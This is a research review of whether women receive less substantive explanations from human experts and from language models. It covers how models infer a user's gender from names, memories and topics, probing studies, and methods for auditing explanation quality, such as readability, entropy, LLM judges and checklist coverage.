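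Women who seemed confident still got worse advice than equally confident men. Some of the visitors told the adviser that they usually made their own financial decisions and had come only because a friend insisted. Planners told an estimated 54 percent of these women, but 19 percent of the men, to buy only individual risky securities. The gap was about half as large among visitors who seemed unconfident, but there were so few visits that the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance.

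Bhattacharya and colleagues explain the results by two motives. Advisers earn more when clients trade individual securities, but they lose clients who recognize bad advice. If planners believe that women know less about finance, they will expect to get away with bad advice more often with women, and they will expect women to be pleased by advice that flatters their stated preferences. In this account, securities firms attract clients who know somewhat more, so advisers there can infer less from a client's gender. The researchers argue that simple dislike of advising women would have produced a gap at both kinds of firm. This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the two kinds of firm employ people with similar attitudes.

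The audit measured what advisers recommended, not how well they explained it. Meetings with planners averaged 28 minutes for women and 33 for men, a difference that could be due to chance. Planners asked women roughly half as many questions as men about topics such as age and marital status, so they had less information to tailor their advice to women. They asked both groups about financial knowledge equally often.

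Other financial studies suggest a disadvantage for women. Bhattacharya and colleagues cite an analysis of about 27,000 meetings at a German bank, which found that advisers were more likely to recommend the bank's own high-cost funds to women. They also cite reports that advisers spend less time with women and offer them fewer products, and that women are nonetheless more satisfied with their advisers than men are.

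### Answers on a programming forum

Written answers are more like a chatbot's output than conversations in a surgery or a bank are. In *Gender Disparities in Stack Overflow’s Community-Based Question Answering*, a study of the largest forum for programmers, Amendola, Rulli and colleagues (2026) found no significant difference in quality between answers written by men and answers written by women. They didn't compare the answers that men and women received, so the result doesn't show that women who ask questions get equally good explanations.

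The researchers inferred gender from usernames and locations, then selected two overlapping sets of questions that both a man and a woman had answered. The smaller set had 24,496 questions. Five language models ranked the answers without seeing who wrote them. If askers undervalued women's answers, cases where they accepted a man's answer but a model ranked a woman's higher would outnumber the reverse. The two kinds of disagreement were about equally common, differing by at most 1.7 percentage points. The models agreed with human evaluators on only 54 to 76 percent of test questions, and a model that ranked answers at random would also show little difference between men and women. But the most accurate model gave much the same result as the others.

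In the study's discussions, men's answers went to men and women roughly in proportion to how many questions each group had asked. Women answered other women somewhat more often than that proportion would predict. But every question in the sample had at least two answers, including one from a woman, so the sample can't show whether other questions from women went unanswered. Some women also use male-sounding usernames, which would hide their gender from both the people answering and the researchers.

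Women report a worse experience of Stack Overflow. Amendola and colleagues describe a 2019 survey in which the site asked nearly 80,000 users what they would change. Words such as "condescending" and "rude" were typical of women's replies, while "complex" and "algorithm" were typical of men's. These replies are evidence about tone. To learn whether women also get less substantive explanations, researchers would need to compare how fully people answer equally difficult questions from men and women.

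### When people explain too much

A condescending answer often explains more than the person wanted. People often call it mansplaining when a man explains to a woman something she already knows, usually without checking first. The assumption that she knows little about the subject can lead someone to overexplain or to leave out an explanation.

Suppose an electrical engineer asks why a ceramic capacitor stores less charge per volt as the voltage across it rises. A useful answer is that electric dipoles in the ceramic line up with the field, and once most of them have lined up, they can't respond much further. A colleague who assumes she is a beginner may instead spend five minutes explaining what a capacitor is and never get to the ceramic. A researcher counting explanations would record that she got plenty, but she got no substantive explanation by the definition used here, because nothing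 she heard answered her question.

This complicates the medical evidence, since doctors who think women understand less might explain more to them. Waitzkin's results suggest that this was not the main reason women got more explanation. Doctors answered women at about the level of their questions and gave the plainer version as well as the technical one, so women who understood the technical version lost only a little time. Women also asked for more after hearing an explanation, which would have been unlikely if the doctor had already told them more than they wanted.

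Roter's review includes a clearer case of speech based on a stereotype, though it concerns age. Caporael and colleagues classed more than 22 percent of the speech directed at residents of one nursing home as baby talk, with simple wording, a high pitch and exaggerated intonation. They concluded that speakers were responding to a stereotype of old people rather than adjusting to what individual residents could understand. People who simplify for women may likewise be responding either to a stereotype or to what the individual woman understands.

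The financial and workplace studies did not count unwanted explanations, so they can't show how often women receive them or whether men receive as many. Measuring them would require a record of both what the speaker said and what the listener already knew.

### What a language model could have learned

Most of these encounters never became text that a language model could learn from. Doctors and planners mostly explain things aloud, and companies keep appraisals confidential. Album reviews and forum posts are public, and Amendola and colleagues note that the models in their study may have learned from Stack Overflow. But a model can learn from such posts to answer women differently only if the text contains both the answer and some sign of the asker's gender.

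A model could also learn the beliefs behind these behaviours from what people write about women in general. Bhattacharya and colleagues cite a 2018 survey in which men in Hong Kong scored higher than women on a test of financial knowledge. A model that had learned about such averages could treat a particular woman as if she knew little about investing, even if its training data included no transcripts of meetings with advisers. It would not necessarily recommend worse investments, because the researchers attribute that behaviour partly to the commission planners earn. But it might give her a simpler explanation or define terms she already uses.

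Music reviews and other public evaluations could teach a model to praise women's work more than equally good work by men, and medical writing could teach it to associate women's symptoms with anxiety. But the doctors gave women more information mainly because women asked more questions. A model that learned to respond to questions as those doctors did would give a woman and a man the same answer to the same question, though a woman might still learn more over a whole conversation by asking more questions.

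## How a language model infers a user's gender

A model that has learned stereotypes about women can apply them to a user only if something in its input suggests that the user is a woman. The input may include a stored fact, such as a first name, from which the model infers a gender. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) calls the stored fact memory and the unstated conclusion inference. In the paper's example, Alice asks ChatGPT to help her write an email requesting sick leave. A model can plausibly guess her job, her relationship with her manager and her health, although she hasn't described any of them.

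### What reaches the model

A language model receives only what the application passes to it. In a chatbot, that usually includes text the user doesn't see, such as the developer's instructions (the system prompt) and any saved memories. If a saved memory includes the user's name, Melissa, the model can receive that name with every question she asks, even one about capacitors.

Many users have a name saved in memory without having asked for it. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States. The memories of 63 percent of participants included a name, though some of those names may have belonged to other people. ChatGPT created 96 percent of the entries without a request to remember or forget something. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) found that over 95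 percent of entries were saved without a request among users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Both studies examined memories saved as separate entries, but in 2026 OpenAI announced a background process, called "dreaming", that builds up ChatGPT's memory from many conversations.

Users seldom state their gender outright. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) reports that explicit mentions of demographic facts were very rare in about 34,500 real conversations. The users were paid research participants, who may disclose less than someone asking for help with a real problem. Health questions give users a reason to say more. Zaman and Hoque found personal health information in 21 percent of 179,057 conversations. Their definition included an age, gender or occupation that the user mentioned as context for a medical question.

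Hobbies and other topics are much more common cues, because every conversation has a topic. From the user's second message on, the input also includes earlier messages. Everything a user types has a writing style, but Van Koevering and Field's experiment showed that a change in style can alter the reply without revealing whether the model inferred a gender. A user's voice can be a cue only if the model processes audio directly instead of receiving a transcript.

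The cues that almost every user gives are therefore vague. A woman who never mentions her gender still raises certain topics and writes in a certain style, and she may give her name.

### Reading the guess from inside the model

Researchers can study what a model has inferred about a user's gender by examining its activations, the numbers that each layer computes as it processes text. They usually use a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on those numbers. Asking the model directly doesn't work well, because models often decline to answer or misdescribe their own reasoning.

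To build one for gender, a researcher collects conversations with users whose gender is known, runs each one through the model, and records the activations $x$ at one layer. The researcher then fits a set of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$P(\text{woman} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

comes out close to 1 for women and close to 0 for men. The language model itself doesn't change. If the probe also works on conversations it wasn't fitted to, a weighted sum of the model's activations is enough to distinguish the two groups.

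Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, used this method to show users a chatbot's guesses about them. They studied Meta's openly available model LLaMa2Chat-13B. They couldn't find real conversations labelled with users' gender, so they had language models write 2,400 conversations involving male or female users. After each conversation they added the words "I think the gender of this user is" and recorded the model's activations at the end of that phrase. The best probe classified 94 percent of 480 held-out conversations correctly. Accuracy generally rose in deeper layers, which suggests that the probe was detecting something the model had computed rather than just the words of the conversation.

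The dashboard beside the chat window showed the current reading for the user's gender, age, education and socioeconomic status, each with a confidence percentage. A user could set gender to male or female and have the chatbot answer again. Nineteen people tried it, most with a background in science or technology. They valued seeing the readings, which helped them notice biased behaviour. Monteiro and colleagues later showed 18 ChatGPT users 215 inferences drawn from the users' own histories. These users were more curious than distressed, and were uncomfortable mainly when an inference misrepresented them or when they didn't want the system to use it.

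The 94 percent figure is weak evidence about real users. Chen and colleagues told the models writing the conversations to make each one reflect the user's gender, so the probe partly learned to recognize how a language model portrays men's and women's speech. Real conversations contain fewer signs of the user's gender.

A probe also can't show that the model uses the information. For example, activations might reveal that a user typed a question in capitals even if the capitals had no effect on the explanation. Chen and colleagues tested for an effect by altering the internal gender signal and comparing the answers. GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to the genders for 93 percent of 30 questions. But they had chosen questions whose answers might depend on gender, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event, so the result shows that the signal can affect an answer but not that it would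 affect one about a circuit.

### What stereotyped hobbies do

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, built 14,000 conversations from templates to separate stereotypes from stated facts. A simulated user introduced themselves, with or without stating a demographic fact, and then raised six topics, such as a favourite food or a hobby. Some conversations used neutral items (bread, watching movies), and others used items that earlier research had linked to a group (beer for men, clothing design for women). The researchers trained their probes only on the introductions, so the probes couldn't learn stereotypes from the items. The probes could return "no information", which is the right answer when the user hasn't stated a demographic fact.

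When the user hadn't stated a gender, topics associated with women made the probes for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B significantly more likely to return "female". The change in OLMo 2 7B could have been due to chance. When asked directly, with questions such as "What is my gender?", no model named the stereotyped group more than 2 percent of the time, so users could rarely have discovered the inference by asking.

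Stating a gender made the inference more accurate but didn't always prevent errors. When users gave their gender and then raised topics associated with another one, the probe for Llama returned the wrong gender in up to 38.6 percent of conversations. The mismatch also affected Gemma's answers. When the researchers asked for advice and creative writing in which the user's gender should matter, the share of Gemma's answers that mentioned only the stereotyped gender rose by 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points, depending on the combination. The other two models showed no consistent rise.

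These requests gave the model a reason to refer to gender, which a question about voltage would not do. The test also counted mentions of a gender, so it can't show whether the explanations were less substantive. Few real users are likely to raise six stereotyped topics in a row.

Gender is much harder to infer from real conversations. Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) used Kimi K2.6, a more powerful model, to predict the demographics of the people in 7,481 conversations. On gender it scored 58.6 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy, against 49.8 for always predicting the most common gender. It predicted "male" too often, so it must have misclassified some women as men. Probes trained on two smaller models did better than chance but were also weak. Even when the researchers reduced the task to two equally common groups, the best scores for any trait were around 70, and the easiest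 trait to detect was proficiency in English, not gender.

The researchers then added questions about salaries, health, law, politics and government benefits to the end of the same conversations. In one of their two collections, average salary recommendations for men and women differed by around $100. Recommendations after two individual conversations could differ by up to $20,000. The topic of a conversation predicted the advice better than the user's identity did. Llama recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower ones after conversations about job hunting or a tight budget.

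A gap between groups can therefore arise even if the model infers nothing about the user. For instance, younger people in the study were more likely to discuss job hunting, which helps explain why they received slightly lower salary figures. If women and men discuss different topics with a chatbot, a similar gap could arise between them, and removing gender from the model's activations might not prevent it. Some chatbots also keep memories of earlier conversations, and months of these could reveal a user's gender even when a single conversation does not.

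### Different cues produce different gaps

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) introduced the method of adding advice questions to real conversations in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*. They found that answers differed by the user's gender and other traits, but they didn't analyse which features of the conversations were responsible. Other researchers used names or explicit statements of gender instead, usually with one kind of cue per experiment. Their results would apply to other kinds of cue only if all cues had the same effect.

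Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, tested whether they do. The study used ten simulated users, or personas, each defined by one trait: three by gender (male, female, non-binary), four by race or ethnicity and three by age. It conveyed each trait through six cues:

- a first name in the system prompt
- a first name in the user's message
- an explicit statement in the system prompt
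- an explicit statement in the user's message
- an earlier conversation written by a real person
- an earlier conversation written by a language model

Each cue came in five versions, such as different names or different conversations. The researchers put 1,666 questions to seven models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and GPT families and collected three answers each time, for a total of 10,530,786 responses, including those given without any cue. The models had to give the same five kinds of advice, judge medical claims, decide who was at fault in disputes posted on Reddit, and write about political issues.

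Overall, answers under different cues correlated strongly with each other, at 0.91 to 0.96. Some of that agreement is expected because the question determines much of the answer. For example, most models will recommend a doctor for an alarming symptom whatever they know about the user. The correlation can therefore be high even when two cues lead to different conclusions about which group is worse off.

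Each cue had 24 chances to show a significant difference between personas, one for each combination of eight tasks and three traits. Names in the system prompt produced one difference, real conversations produced nine, and explicit statements in the user's message produced 20. Of the 15 cases in which real conversations showed no difference, 12 showed one under some other cue. Another cue reproduced exactly the same differences in only two of the nine cases where real conversations showed any.

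Gemma 3 27B's answer to one health question depended on how the user's gender was conveyed. The model answered yes when it had no gender cue, and yes to all three genders after a real conversation. When given a name, it answered yes only if the name was a man's. When users stated their gender in the message, it answered no to everyone. A researcher who tested only names would have reported a disadvantage for women that did not appear with real conversations or stated gender.

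Weeber and colleagues suggest that a model may take an explicit statement of gender as a sign that the user wants gender to matter. If so, experiments that include "I am a woman" in the prompt overestimate the effect on women who never state their gender, though they may be accurate for women who do. The clearest gender gaps involved non-binary personas, whose answers differed from those given to men, women or both in six of the eight tasks. There was less evidence of a difference between women and men. The number of significant results also doesn't measure how large the differences were, and with this many responses even a small difference can be significant.

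Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, using 14.8 million prompts that asked for advice on health, salaries and law. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and the more capable GPT-5.2, and presented names and explicit labels as saved memories. To signal race, they also translated the questions into African American English. Dialect and explicit labels most often produced a gap between Black and White users, while names and earlier conversations usually produced little or none. The two studies agree that explicit statements have stronger effects than names, but Weeber and colleagues did not test dialect.

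The differences by gender were small and inconsistent. In the health tests, models told women to seek care at a rate between 2.3 percent lower and 0.7 percent higher than men, depending on the model and the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues produced clear gaps in opposite directions. A researcher relying on one cue would have got the direction wrong 22.6 percent of the time, if the direction most cues supported is taken as correct. The gender gaps found using names never ran against that majority, so names are a steadier cue than real conversations, though a weak one.

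Unlike the other cues, dialect and women-associated style change the wording of the question itself, so a model that barely reacts to names could plausibly still react strongly to style. But both studies relied almost entirely on answers of yes, no or a number. In the one task that asked for longer text, Weeber and colleagues found few differences in the text's political stance, and they did not measure how much it explained.

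### Recognizing a gender without acting on it

Speech models give the clearest evidence that a model can recognize a user's gender and still make little use of it. Ambilduke and colleagues asked eight speech models to classify speakers by gender, and on average the models identified women correctly 95.2 percent of the time and men 83.2 percent. The researchers then had the models choose between continuations that fit a stereotype and ones that contradicted it. Compared with a transcript of the same words, a woman's voice increased stereotyped choices by 2.1 percentage points on average, and a man's voice reduced them by 1.4. Stating the speaker's gender in text, in addition to the voice, raised them by 4.7 points for women and 3.4 for men. Most of the stereotyping was already present in the underlying text model.

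The models made little use of the voice even when instructed to. In one test they had to recommend the men's or women's version of a product to suit the speaker. They chose correctly for 66.4 percent of women and 51.1 percent of men, where guessing would give 50 percent. On health questions the figures were 82.6 percent for women and 31.9 percent for men. But the models also chose the women's answer 77.9 percent of the time when given only a transcript, so the high figure for women doesn't show that they had adapted to women. When the text stated the speaker's gender, nearly all their choices were correct. The models could therefore recognize gender from a voice and adapt to a stated gender, but they rarely adapted their answers to the gender they heard. The voices were synthetic, and real speech may provide stronger or weaker cues.

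Tonneau and colleagues found that OLMo 2 never classified a user as Black from dialect, yet its answers changed more with dialect than those of the other two models. It seems to have responded to the wording without identifying the group. A model could also respond to hedges and tag questions without inferring gender, and a probe for gender would not detect this.

The link between a model's internal signals and changes in its answers has to be tested for each model. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, compared pairs of conversations that covered the same topics with and without gender cues, then asked for five film recommendations. For each of 50 pairs, they measured how much the cues changed the model's activations and how many more of the recommended films matched a stereotype. With cues associated with women, the two measures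 correlated at 0.66 in Llama 3 8B and at 0.66 and 0.69 in two Qwen models. The correlation in Phi-4 was 0.26, which could be due to chance. They could not calculate a correlation for Mistral 7B because the number of stereotyped films changed in too few pairs or too uniformly.

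## How differences between answers are measured

When a model answers yes or no, or names a salary, a researcher can compare its answers to women and men directly. Explanations are harder to compare because two good explanations of the same circuit may not share a sentence. Researchers therefore convert each explanation into a number first, but some numbers barely change when an explanation loses its substance.

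### An audit from start to finish

Researchers can test whether a chatbot explains less to users it takes to be women by starting with real requests. Eloundou and colleagues used about 1.1 million requests from ChatGPT subscribers, sorted into 66 tasks such as debugging code and solving physics problems. They kept only the first message of each conversation, because a different first reply might have changed what the user wrote next. Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Do LLMs Have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?*, took 434 questions about education, jobs, investments and health from Reddit, Quora and the financial site MarketWatch.

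Before seeing any answers, a researcher sets aside the requests for which women and men should get different answers. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, had a language model sort 2,582 pairs of requests that differed only in gender or race, following a policy written with experts. The model put 1,737 pairs in the group that should get the same answer and 379 in the group that should not. For the other 466, the same answer or different answers were acceptable. The team acknowledges that people could dispute these labels.

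The researcher then adds a gender cue to each request to make a counterfactual pair. The cue must not change what the user asks for. Prabhune and colleagues changed a question about applying to medical school at 27 to one about applying "at 27 for a woman", which a model could read as a request for advice specific to women. A stored name avoids this problem, and using several names prevents the result from depending on one unusual name. Eloundou and colleagues drew two names per gender for each request, which gave them four comparisons between a woman's answer and a man's.

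Next she sends each version several times. Demir and colleagues collected four answers to each version, and Prabhune and colleagues collected 50 in part of their study. Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, turned off the models' random sampling for a study of Chilean names, which makes replies repeatable. But a trivial change of wording can still switch a model from one likely answer to another, so a single request is weak evidence however often she repeats it. Eloundou and colleagues found that ChatGPT's suggestions for "ECE" projects differed between two names, but that the difference disappeared when "5" was changed to "some" in the request.

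After scoring the answers, she subtracts the variation that would have occurred anyway. If $D_{\text{between}}$ is the average difference between answers to the woman's and the man's version, and $D_{\text{within}}$ is the average difference between repeated answers to the same version, then the part due to the cue is

$$D_{\text{cue}} = D_{\text{between}} - D_{\text{within}}.$$

Prabhune and colleagues asked GPT-4o which of two answers contained more information. It chose a winner at least 93 percent of the time, and they concluded that women and men often get substantially different answers to individual questions. But they didn't have GPT-4o compare two answers to the same version of a question. It would probably have chosen a winner there too, so gender need not be the cause of the differences.

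Finally, she corrects for the number of comparisons. At the usual 5 percent level, about one comparison in 20 will look significant by chance. Prabhune and colleagues compared women's and men's answers on three measures, in four subjects, for four models. One of the 48 results was significant, fewer than the two or so expected by chance alone. The Bonferroni correction, which Eloundou and colleagues used, divides the 5 percent by the number of comparisons, so the threshold for each of 48 results would be about 0.1 percent. Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) used a less strict method in *Compounding Disadvantage*, an audit of explanations written for invented Indian and American students. That method limits the expected share of false findings among those reported.

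Neither method helps if a researcher tries ten measures and counts only the one that worked, so Abeliuk and colleagues recommend choosing measures in advance. They acknowledge that their correction did not cover every combination of subject, model and measure.

### Length, grade level and vocabulary

The simplest measure is the number of words, $W$. Grade level also uses the number of sentences, $S$, and syllables, $Y$. The most common version is the Flesch-Kincaid formula:

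$$G = 0.39\,\frac{W}{S} + 11.8\,\frac{Y}{W} - 15.59$$

Gupta and colleagues average a grade-level score with two similar scores and treat the result as a measure of how complex the instruction a student receives is. Van Koevering and Field also compare grade levels, and how sophisticated the vocabulary is.

Shannon entropy measures how varied the words are. If $p(w)$ is the share of an answer's words that are the word $w$, then

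$$H = -\sum_{w} p(w)\log_2 p(w).$$

Entropy is high when an answer uses many different words about equally often. Prabhune and colleagues use it as a proxy for how much information an answer contains. They define it over words, but their published procedure calculates it from characters. That would make it even less informative, because most English prose has a similar mix of letters.

An invented answer to the circuit question shows what these measures can miss: "In this circuit, the current reaches its peak before the voltage does. The current carries charge onto the plates of the capacitor. The voltage can rise only as that charge builds up. The gap between the two peaks is a quarter of a cycle."

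The second and third sentences explain the mechanism. With them, the answer has 44 words, 4 sentences and 60 syllables, and a grade level of 4.79. Without them, it has 24 words, 2 sentences and 32 syllables, and a grade level of 4.82. Removing them barely changes the grade level because the remaining sentences and words are, on average, about as long.

When an answer leaves out the explanation of how something works, its word count and entropy fall only because the answer is shorter. They may not fall if the model replaces the explanation with reassurance of similar length, such as "This idea puzzles nearly everyone who meets it at first. You will get used to it after some more practice."

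| Answer | Words | Grade level | Word entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the mechanism | 44 | 4.79 | 4.69 |
| Mechanism deleted | 24 | 4.82 | 4.17 |
| Mechanism replaced by reassurance | 44 | 4.79 | 5.14 |

The reassuring answer matches the original explanation in length and grade level, but its entropy is higher because it introduces new words, while the explanation repeats words such as "charge" and "the". Good technical writing often has low entropy because it uses the same term for the same thing. Grade level has another weakness in science and mathematics, because the formula has no rule for counting the syllables in $i = C\,dv/dt$.

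### Distance between meanings

An embedding is a long list of numbers that represents a text, calculated so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers often compare two embeddings, $u$ and $v$, by their cosine distance:

$$d(u,v) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The cosine distance between two answers' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent their text, is zero when the lists point in the same direction. It can detect a change in content even when length and reading grade level stay the same, but it doesn't show which answer is better. It may also increase because one answer mentions "Emily" and the other "John", while removing a sentence from a long answer may barely change it.

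Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2026), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, used embeddings to compare feedback on student essays. To measure random variation, they sent 300 essays to each model again without changing anything. GPT-5 mini's two sets of feedback were 0.1610 apart on average, and 0.1612 apart when the researchers shuffled the feedback. This is puzzling, because comments on the same essay should be more alike than comments on different essays. If the unshuffled pairs did match by essay, as their description indicates, the measure barely distinguished feedback on the same essay from feedback on different essays, so it would be unlikely to detect one missing reason.

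### Language models as judges

A model can also read the answers and judge them. Eloundou and colleagues gave GPT-4o pairs of answers and asked whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would represent a harmful stereotype. As with the "ECE" requests, chance alone produces some such pairs, so they subtracted the pairs that reversed the stereotype:

$$\text{net stereotype rate} = \frac{\text{stereotyped pairs} - \text{reverse-stereotyped pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

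If 30 of 1,000 pairs fit the stereotype and 10 reverse it, the net rate is 2 percent. When the researchers identified which answer had gone to which group, GPT-4o classified nearly any difference as a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after they swapped the labels. Hiding the groups reduced the problem. The researchers also gave it each pair in both orders, in case it favoured the first answer.

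The net rate was designed to detect stereotypes, so it may not count an answer to a woman that only leaves out the derivative. Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out. If women get less substantive explanations in physics and men get less substantive explanations in biology, the net rate could be zero.

Eloundou and colleagues also asked GPT-4o which answer in each pair used simpler language or more technical terms. Its ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.86 for gender stereotypes, 0.67 for technical terms and 0.48 for simple language. In one example, a user asked for the mistake in "I are to finish this". One reply explained that the verb has to match its subject, and the other just offered corrected sentences. GPT-4o was certain that the reply with the explanation used simpler language, while people leaned slightly towards the other.

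The instructions can also bias the judge. Prabhune and colleagues told their judge that more information could mean "bigger size of the text" or more options. They also always put the man's answer first. A bias towards long answers, or towards whichever came first, could therefore have made it look as if men got more information.

A judge may score identical answers differently if it is given the gender cue. Demir and colleagues tested this with a reward model, a program trained to predict which answers people prefer, by changing only the gender in the request and keeping the answer the same. The reward model scored the answer higher with the man's version of the request in 73.8 percent of comparisons. The judges in their main evaluation were still given the cue. Each judge received one answer and had to estimate whether its assessment would change if the gender were different, without access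 to the answer the model gave the other group. Taking the median of three judges limits the influence of one bad judge, but it doesn't remove a bias they share.

Even when the cue is hidden, models that judge answers are poor at detecting what is missing, which matters especially for this question. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested judges on notes of medical consultations. They made pairs of notes that were identical except for one error, and measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below the correct one. Guessing would give 0.50. Across eight ways of setting up the judge, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when the researchers had added or altered a fact, but 0.50 to 0.63 when they had removed one. Rewording the instructions or combining several votes did not make the judges usable for finding omissions.

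Model judges may miss omissions because an omission leaves no text to check. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that models had trouble identifying missing text even when they could compare an edited document with the original, and that they did worse when less was missing. A single missing step in an explanation may therefore be harder to catch than an answer that lacks substance throughout.

The weakness that Fox and colleagues measured makes some evidence that women and men get equally good answers less convincing. Eloundou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate answers for completeness, among other qualities, and found no significant difference by gender. If GPT-4o has the same weakness, it could have given similar ratings to an answer that included the mechanism and one that left it out.

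### How many pairs an audit needs

In Eloundou and colleagues' audit, GPT-4o judged the answer given to the user with a woman's name to be the simpler one 52.1 percent of the time, counting ties as half. With no difference between the answers, the figure would be 50 percent. If the underlying scores follow a bell curve, the result corresponds to an effect size of about 0.07, roughly a third of what researchers usually call small.

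To have an 80 percent chance of detecting such a split at the 5 percent level, a researcher needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.25}{(0.521 - 0.5)^2} \approx 4{,}400$$

pairs. The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent level, the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of success, and the 0.25 is the variance of a choice between two equally likely options. If she tests 20 features and applies the Bonferroni correction, she needs about 8,500. Ties reduce the number somewhat, while using several pairs from the same request increases it, because those pairs aren't independent.

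A test with 100 pairs would have only about a 7 percent chance of producing a significant result. Eloundou and colleagues had the opposite problem because they used 100,000 requests for this comparison, enough to make differences of less than one percentage point significant.

A noisy judge makes the size of a gap harder to interpret. Suppose the woman's answer is simpler in 60 percent of pairs, and the judge identifies the simpler answer correctly 60 percent of the time. It will pick the woman's answer in $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 52$ percent of pairs, so a gap of 10 points from an even split will look like 2 points. Eloundou and colleagues expect the opposite error. They think people's ratings would be even closer to 50 percent than GPT-4o's, because GPT-4o reacts to differences people don't see.

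### Scoring against a checklist

A more direct measure would be the share of the necessary explanation that each user received. Before seeing any answers, an expert would list the mechanisms, steps, caveats and terms that a good answer to each request needs. A scorer who doesn't know the gender cue would then check each item separately. If an answer contains $k$ of the $K$ items, its coverage is $k/K$. The gap is the average coverage of answers to men minus the average coverage of answers to women.

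For the circuit question, the list might have four items: the circuit contains a capacitor, current carries charge onto its plates, the voltage rises as the charge builds up, and the lead is a quarter of a cycle. The original answer in the example includes all four, while the shortened and reassuring answers include only the last.

The results from Fox and colleagues support this approach. When they had a model list the facts established in a consultation and check the note for each one, the model found some omissions that ordinary judges had missed. One version flagged 24.6 percent of the notes with omissions and 2.7 percent of the complete ones. Another, which did all the work in a single prompt, flagged 36.9 percent of the notes with omissions and 6.2 percent of the complete ones. Both versions still missed most of the notes with omissions. If a scorer catches half of all omissions regardless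 of the user's gender, the measured gap will be about half the real one. Human experts may do better. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors.

A medical note can be checked against what was said in the consultation, but an answer to a question about a circuit has no transcript to check against, and experts may disagree about what it should include. Written criteria can help graders agree. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of medical facts without shared criteria, agreement beyond chance was 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect. With a written guide it was 0.66, although the models and facts also differed between the two tests.

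The list should also accept different ways of explaining the same thing, such as a derivative or a sentence about charge. If it includes everything an expert could add, answers will score higher simply for being long.

Scorers also need to recognize correct ideas expressed in plain words. *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations* (2026) compared eleven automated ways of scoring students' physics explanations. In five of them, poorer language was significantly associated with scores that understated the student's understanding. A scorer with this flaw could mark down a chatty answer that explains the mechanism well. Researchers can check for both problems by rewriting complete answers in a plainer style and by deleting one item at a time; only the deletions should lower the score.

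Abeliuk and colleagues propose having a model rate answers against a list of the information each task requires. In their study of names, however, they used general 1-to-5 ratings of technicality and helpfulness, which had correlations of 0.56 and 0.42, respectively, with human ratings. Fox and colleagues built and tested such lists but didn't study gender. Neither group compared how many required items women and men received.

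Writing the lists would take experts far longer than running an automatic formula, so an audit that used them would probably cover hundreds of requests rather than hundreds of thousands. With 400 pairs, the audit would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an average gap in coverage of 0.14 standard deviations of the paired differences. It could miss a gap as small as the one in simple language, but it would show whether women were missing explanations or only getting them in different words.

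## Technical detail when the user is named or described as a woman

Models' explanations seem to change very little when the user has a woman's name or is explicitly described as a woman. In the largest audit, answers to users with women's and men's names scored equally well for quality, although answers to women's names were slightly more often the simpler ones. Two studies that described students to a model as male or female found more consistent effects of income and disability than of gender. The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier.

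### OpenAI's audit of names

Eloundou and colleagues took requests that ChatGPT subscribers had made between late 2023 and January 9, 2024, and had six OpenAI models answer them again for users with different names. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1-preview and o1-mini. The 66 tasks include debugging code, solving physics problems, and explaining mathematical concepts and medical conditions. Only about 30 percent of requests fitted any of the tasks, so the researchers also tested a random sample of all requests.

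To signal gender, the study used the 15 most common girls' names and the 15 most common boys' names among American births from 1960 to 2023, such as Jennifer, Melissa, Michael and David. These names are strong cues because more than 98 percent of the babies given each one were of the same gender. At the time, ChatGPT had access to a user's name in about 15 percent of conversations.

The model received the name either as a saved memory or through custom instructions, a profile in which users describe themselves. The profile came with a note that it was irrelevant to 99 percent of requests. In GPT-4o-mini, stereotyped differences were about twice as common with memories as with custom instructions. The note may be part of the reason, but the researchers didn't test its effect separately.

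GPT-4o rated GPT-4o-mini's answers to 100,000 random requests on nine criteria, including accuracy, completeness and clarity, using a scale of 1 to 5. On every criterion, the average ratings for users with women's and men's names differed by less than 0.1 percent, which could have been due to chance. That is at most 0.005 points, equivalent to one answer in 200 losing a single point. Because model judges often miss omissions, even a gap this small doesn't rule out a common shortfall in answers to women.

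The criteria also partly reward simplicity, since clarity included avoiding unnecessary jargon and conciseness included avoiding wordiness. An answer that left out a technical term could therefore do worse on completeness but better on clarity. The researchers ran this test only on GPT-4o-mini, so it doesn't cover the other five models.

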